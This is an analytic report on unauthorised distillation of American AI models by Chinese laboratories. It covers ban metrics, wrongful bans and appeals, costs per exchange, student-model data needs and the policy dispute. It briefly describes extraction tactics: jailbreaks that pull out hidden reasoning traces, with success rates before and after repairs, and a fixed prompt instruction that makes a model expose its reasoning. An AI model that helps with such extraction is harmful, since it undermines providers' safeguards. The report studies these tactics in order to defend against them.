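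Competition law may limit what rivals can share. Competitors who agree not to serve a particular customer may be breaking antitrust rules, even if each had a good reason to refuse. It is safer for them to exchange facts about an attack and decide separately how to respond. AI companies were unsure how much the existing guidance allowed and wanted the government to clarify it, according to The Slop News' *ai rivals unite against chinese model theft*. The site is a news aggregator and a weak source, though it attributes the claim to people familiar with the discussions. It also reports that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a centre to share and analyse information about attacks.

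Privacy also limits what providers can share. Network and email addresses can identify people, and prompts may contain their confidential work. A provider can instead share a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the data. If two companies' fingerprints match, they know they have the same card or template without exchanging either. A simple fingerprint protects card numbers poorly, though, because a computer can try every possible number until one matches, so the companies would have to include a secret key in the calculation.

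If three providers all ban every account that any one of them reports, an innocent customer reported by mistake loses access to all three companies' models. It would be fairer for the other two to investigate the account and ban it only on their own evidence.

### Government action

In April 2026 the White House published a memo in which Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign to distil American models. He referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and to jailbreaking, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. By July, officials had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told reporters that month that public concern was reasonable but that the solution was ultimately technical. The agencies' advisory followed in September, and China's Ministry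 of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique.

日本時事新聞 reports that in November OpenAI supported both tighter export controls on chips and legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract models' capabilities.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the activity as a breach of their terms of service, which Toner describes as a contractual violation. A breach is enough to close an account. Suing for damages is harder, because the provider would have to prove in court who was behind the account, and the name on it may be false or belong to a reseller.

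Sanctions name a company, so the company cannot evade them by opening new accounts. But a mistaken sanction does far more damage than a mistaken account ban, so it should require much better evidence. The September advisory would be a poor basis for a sanction because it contains errors about dates.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

In *Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer posting as dima7711 says OpenAI closed his account for "Distillation". His iPhone app for chatting with AI models sends users' requests to his server, which forwards them to OpenAI. He had limited how much each user could send and made sure that only his app could reach the server, so he thought distillation through the app was impossible in principle.

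Those precautions do not rule out distillation, because a distiller could use the app through many user accounts. To OpenAI, a server that forwards strangers' varied requests also looks rather like a reseller. The customer seems to have recognised part of this, since he asked for approximate times or examples so he could find and block any abusive users himself.

His description of the appeal is more troubling. He had waited four days for a reply to a form. According to OpenAI's email, he could appeal by replying to it, but when he did, he got an automatic message that the company could not find his account. OpenAI had also blocked his personal ChatGPT account, which held hundreds of important chats. Nobody has confirmed his story, and other forum users could only refer him back to OpenAI.

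In *Working hard to undersanding working of api, openai blocks your access*, another customer reports being given the same reason for losing access. He had been building an automation system in which a model repeatedly chose among fictional tools, and he suspected that the repetitive requests had triggered the ban, which is plausible but which he could not confirm. Someone in the thread pointed out that OpenAI had documented a process called distillation, which let customers use one of its models to train another. A customer given only the word "Distillation" as a reason may therefore not understand what he did wrong.

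Providers have a reason to be vague about why they banned an account, because a precise explanation would help a real distiller avoid the next ban. They could still say whether the problem was resale, attempts to extract reasoning or suspected training of a competing model. This would reveal little about the detector and give an honest customer a specific accusation to answer. Providers could also let banned customers download their old chats without weakening security, since those customers have already seen them.

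Anthropic charges for the requests it blocks and acknowledges that this is a drawback, according to 日本時事新聞. A wrongly flagged customer may pay for answers they never receive. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI gave no rate of wrongful blocks when it described its defences in November.

Figures on appeals would help, but they can understate the number of wrongful bans. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 400 customers appeal and 100 win. By the provider's own judgement, at least 1 percent of the bans were wrong. If one in five wrongly banned customers appealed and every justified appeal succeeded, the true figure would be 5 percent. The figures would also leave out customers who try to appeal but cannot get the appeal delivered, as dima7711 says happened to him.

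## Measuring whether the defences work

Providers usually measure success by how many accounts they act against, such as the thousands to tens of thousands a week that OpenAI reported in 2026. That number rises when detection improves, but also when there are more distillers. Suppose a provider bans 5,000 of the 10,000 accounts that distillers use one month, then bans 8,000 the next. In the second month it may have caught 80 percent of 10,000 accounts, or still 50 percent of 16,000.

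Faster detection leads to more bans, because operators replace the accounts they lose. An operator who wants a million exchanges needs 1,000 accounts if each lasts 1,000 exchanges, and 10,000 if each lasts only 100. With faster detection, the provider bans ten times as many accounts, but the operator still gets the million exchanges. The ban count also includes honest customers banned by mistake, and it may fall if distillers move to a cloud platform where the provider can't see them.

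OpenAI wants distillers to get less material, pay more for it and wait longer. A provider can measure all of these, at least roughly.

### Better measures than bans

The most direct measure is how many exchanges an operator obtains before the provider blocks it. The operator's total matters more than the average per account, since an operator with enough accounts can lose each one quickly and still collect a large dataset. Anthropic has published totals for several campaigns, but not how much each operator collected before and after detection. The average can also be hard to calculate. Dividing Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by the roughly 3,500 accounts it used on its busiest day gives about 43,000 per account, but Alibaba probably used many more accounts over the three months.

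The best published case for time to detection is OpenAI's July campaign, which by CyberScoop's dates lasted 27 days from the earliest known activity to full disruption. OpenAI may have recognised the requests as extraction at any point in between, or found the earliest ones in its logs afterwards. Average detection times would also be too low, because they leave out campaigns that nobody has found. A provider can avoid this problem by paying testers to run a campaign of known size and starting date, and measuring how long its staff take to notice.

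Resale prices for access would show whether bans hurt resellers. If resellers have to buy more accounts, or pay more for each, they will probably charge more. An outsider could track this without the provider's help by buying the same set of answers from the same resellers every week, after checking that the answers come from the advertised model. Wu and colleagues' study of 20 resellers compared prices at one time. Half of the resellers charged less than the official price, which hardly suggests that access was scarce, though some were probably selling a cheaper model. A series of prices from before and after a large wave of bans would be much more informative, but no provider has published one.

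A provider could improve all these figures by banning anyone who looks slightly suspicious, so it should publish its false-positive rate beside them. Of the two companies, only Anthropic has given a rate, and it is unclear what that rate counts.

Providers most want to know how good a student model becomes when trained on the answers that got through. OpenAI and the Cornell researchers have trained student models, but on data generated for their experiments. A provider that has caught a campaign could train an open model on the answers the operator received, if it still has them in its logs. It would first have to remove the confidential material in relayed requests. No provider has published such a test.

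### What an exchange costs the distiller

Account-level defences can make distillation more expensive even when they don't stop it. If the price of an exchange is p, an account costs a to set up and the operator obtains n exchanges from it before a ban, then each exchange costs

c = p + a/n

The cost a covers whatever the sign-up checks require, such as a phone number, a payment card or somebody else's face. It varies by provider and country, so the $20 used here is an assumption. Published campaigns give rough values for n. For example, Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports 770,609 exchanges in ten days through Zhipu's 273 accounts, or about 2,823 per account. The last column of the table shows the effect of an identity check that forces the operator to pay a helper an assumed $40 for each account.

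| Campaign | Exchanges per account (n) | Account cost per exchange (a = $20) | Added by a $40 helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, ten days | 2,823 | 0.7 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Alibaba, spring 2026 | 1,152 | 1.7 cents | 3.5 cents |
| Moonshot relay | 56 | 36 cents | 71 cents |
| OpenAI's July campaign, two peak days | 4 | $5 | $10 |

These averages are only proxies for n, because some accounts may have kept working after the period covered. The OpenAI figure is especially doubtful because it covers only requests that fitted one pattern, and the same users may have collected plenty of useful answers in other ways.

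Identity checks raise a, the cost of each account. A $40 helper adds only 3.5 cents to the cost of each exchange at Alibaba's rate of use, but $10 at four exchanges per account. Identity checks therefore deter distillers much more when the provider also detects them early, which lowers n, the number of exchanges per account. Halving n raises a/n as much as doubling a does.

The formula divides the cost of an account by how long it lasts, so the effects of the two defences multiply. If accounts cost ten times as much and lasted a tenth as long, Alibaba's cost per exchange would rise from 1.7 cents to about $1.74. The 28.8 million exchanges of its spring campaign would then have required 250,000 accounts costing $50 million, and finding 250,000 people to pass the identity checks might have been harder than finding the money. But such early bans would probably affect more honest customers.

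A distiller keeps buying as long as an exchange is worth more to it than c. If an expert charges $60 to write one worked solution, a strong model's answer is a bargain even at $5. If an exchange produces 2,800 tokens at $25 per million, p is 7 cents. Alibaba's spring campaign would then have cost about $2.5 million, of which $500,000 went on accounts. Neither sum would deter a laboratory that can afford to train large models.

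Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for US sanctions, calls private defences "triage" because the distiller expects a large benefit and almost no penalty. This argument fits the spring campaign, where accounts made up only a fifth of the assumed cost. It is less convincing when a distiller gets only a few exchanges from each account, particularly if a free open model such as R1 is nearly as good a teacher.

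An operator who wants hidden reasoning also pays for failed attempts, so if a share s of the requests succeeds, each trace costs c/s. With four requests per account, c is $5.07. A trace would then cost about $9.40 at the 54 percent success rate in OpenAI's tests of its old safeguards, and over $2,500 at the 0.2 percent rate after the repairs. No plausible identity check would raise the price that much. But an operator with one reliable method would pay far less, and someone who only wants ordinary answers would pay nothing extra.

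### How much data a student needs

A higher price matters little to a distiller who needs only a few exchanges. *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), showed early on how few can be enough. They collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, chose 1,000 for their difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on those.

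The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The student solved 15, and 17 when the researchers made it think for longer before answering. A student trained on all 59,000 examples solved 16, about the same, while one trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random solved only 11. With so few problems, a difference of one or two could be luck, but the jump from 8 to 15 is large.

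Much larger datasets produce better students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a student of the same size trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek's own model R1 had helped produce. That student got 72.6 percent on the same competition, compared with 50 to 57 percent for the student in *s1*. Eight hundred times as much data came with a gain of 16 to 23 percentage points, or roughly five to eight points for each tenfold increase. The comparison is crude because the teachers and the training methods also differed.

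In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training-set size more systematically, with smaller student models. The students' scores kept rising as the set grew towards its final 1.2 million examples. They also found that students learned more from the traces of QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model, than from those of R1, so the strongest model is not necessarily the best teacher.

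If gains grow this slowly, a provider has to block nearly all of a campaign to make much difference. At seven points for each tenfold increase in data, blocking 90 percent of the exchanges would lower the student's score by only about seven points. The table combines these dataset sizes with the cost formula, again assuming p = 7 cents and a = $20.

| Examples needed | At n = 1,152 | At n = 56 | At n = 4 |
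|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, as in *s1* | $87 | $427 | $5,070 |
| 800,000, as for DeepSeek's student | $70,000 | $342,000 | $4.1 million |
| 28.8 million, as in Alibaba's spring campaign | $2.5 million | $12.3 million | $146 million |

No realistic change to account costs would stop somebody who needs 1,000 answers. According to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They translated and processed these with GPT-4o mini to make 10,750 examples in two languages, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. At the spring campaign's average, five accounts could have supplied the answers, too few for a provider to find by looking for a large cluster. At the other extreme, account costs of $146 million might well deter a laboratory.

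### Learning a format and learning a skill

The small datasets probably work because the student model had already learned most of the mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples mainly taught it to use that reasoning.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained a similar student on 17,000 reasoning traces and then corrupted the traces in different ways. Traces that ended in wrong answers lowered the student's accuracy by only 3.2 percent compared with correct ones, while shuffling or deleting steps did much more damage. The student apparently learned how to work through a long problem, for instance by checking a step and going back when it fails, more than it learned the content of each step.

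A format like that does not give a student model knowledge it lacks. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated most of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's. But training on even 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers barely improved the models' scores on general tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic. The models learned ChatGPT's confident style, but became more capable mainly on tasks that the training data covered closely.

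These were small models that predated reasoning traces, so the result is weak evidence of what Alibaba could do today. It does suggest why someone who wants a model to program, use tools and carry out long tasks would collect millions of exchanges, since the data has to cover many different situations. The laboratory also needs computing power to train on them, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that a student model's abilities depend partly on how much is available.

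### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the accused companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it. But while scale shows how much a company wanted the answers, it is only indirect evidence of how much those answers improved its models.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the official training of the model and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure would therefore understate DeepSeek's total spending even if the company had never used an American model.

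Anthropic makes the weaker claim that its Chinese rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not say exactly how large. He argued that distillation lets a rival obtain the results of reinforcement learning, which is increasingly important to the strongest models.

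DeepSeek's own research gives this argument some support. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, while the student that had learned from R1 scored 72.6 percent. This shows how much a strong teacher can help, although the distillation was not unauthorised, since R1 was DeepSeek's own model. DeepSeek also thought that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

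Others, including Nathan Lambert, think that the reported volumes explain little of the Chinese laboratories' progress. Lambert is a researcher who has worked on the open Olmo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. The February figure for DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges, best supports this view. At 2,800 tokens each, these exchanges come to 420 million tokens, about 0.003 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek originally trained V3. A fairer comparison is with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its smaller student models, because developers normally use distilled answers at that later stage of training. The 150,000 exchanges are still less than a fifth of that number, and some of them only asked Claude to grade answers. According to Mediafax, sources in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs.

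The argument that the volumes are too small to matter became harder to sustain in September. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are more than a hundred times the size of the *OpenThoughts* dataset, so they would make a larger training set even if only one in a hundred were usable. Infobae reports that Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude set out its reasoning before answering, then turned the results into training data. If Anthropic's account is right, Alibaba collected enough to make a real difference to the later stages of training. That is still far from showing that distillation is the core of its work, because Alibaba also had to build a capable base model and run its own reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified the role of distillation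 in China's AI sector in their disclosures.

Some evidence of distillation comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters found an April 2025 study in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. Publications like this confirm that the company has trained on American models' outputs, but don't show how much those outputs contributed to its main products.

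All sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports limits on the export of advanced chips to China, and fast progress by Chinese laboratories looks like evidence that the limits have failed. If the progress came from Claude, that evidence largely disappears. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai also links the accusation to the case for export controls. American officials have threatened sanctions over the same claims. The accused companies want credit for their own work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American firms use them, but Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models. Researchers who build open models often rely on distillation themselves, so broad restrictions on it would hurt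 them.

### What an independent test would need

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the disputed answers and once without. Repeating a laboratory's whole training would cost far too much, but a tester could start from a copy of the model saved before the distilled data went in and repeat only the later stages. Only the accused laboratory has that copy, the rest of the training data and the exact training recipe, while the provider has the best record of which answers came from its model. An auditor would need material from both companies, under an agreement that stopped either from seeing the other's. Neither company has much reason to agree, since the laboratory could expose itself to sanctions and the provider could find that its losses were smaller than it had claimed.

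A provider could run a rougher test alone by taking an open base model that the laboratory published before a campaign, training it on the answers the campaign collected, and comparing it with the laboratory's next release. If the trained model matched the new release on coding but not on other skills, that would suggest the answers had helped with coding. But the laboratory might have reached the same level with its own data, so the test would show only that the answers could have produced the improvement.

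Outsiders could also track a laboratory's progress after a provider cuts it off for several months. If distillation from that provider's models is essential, the laboratory's next models should improve more slowly, especially at the skills it had been targeting. For the test to work, the provider would also have to block access through resellers and cloud platforms, and the laboratory could still switch to another company's model.
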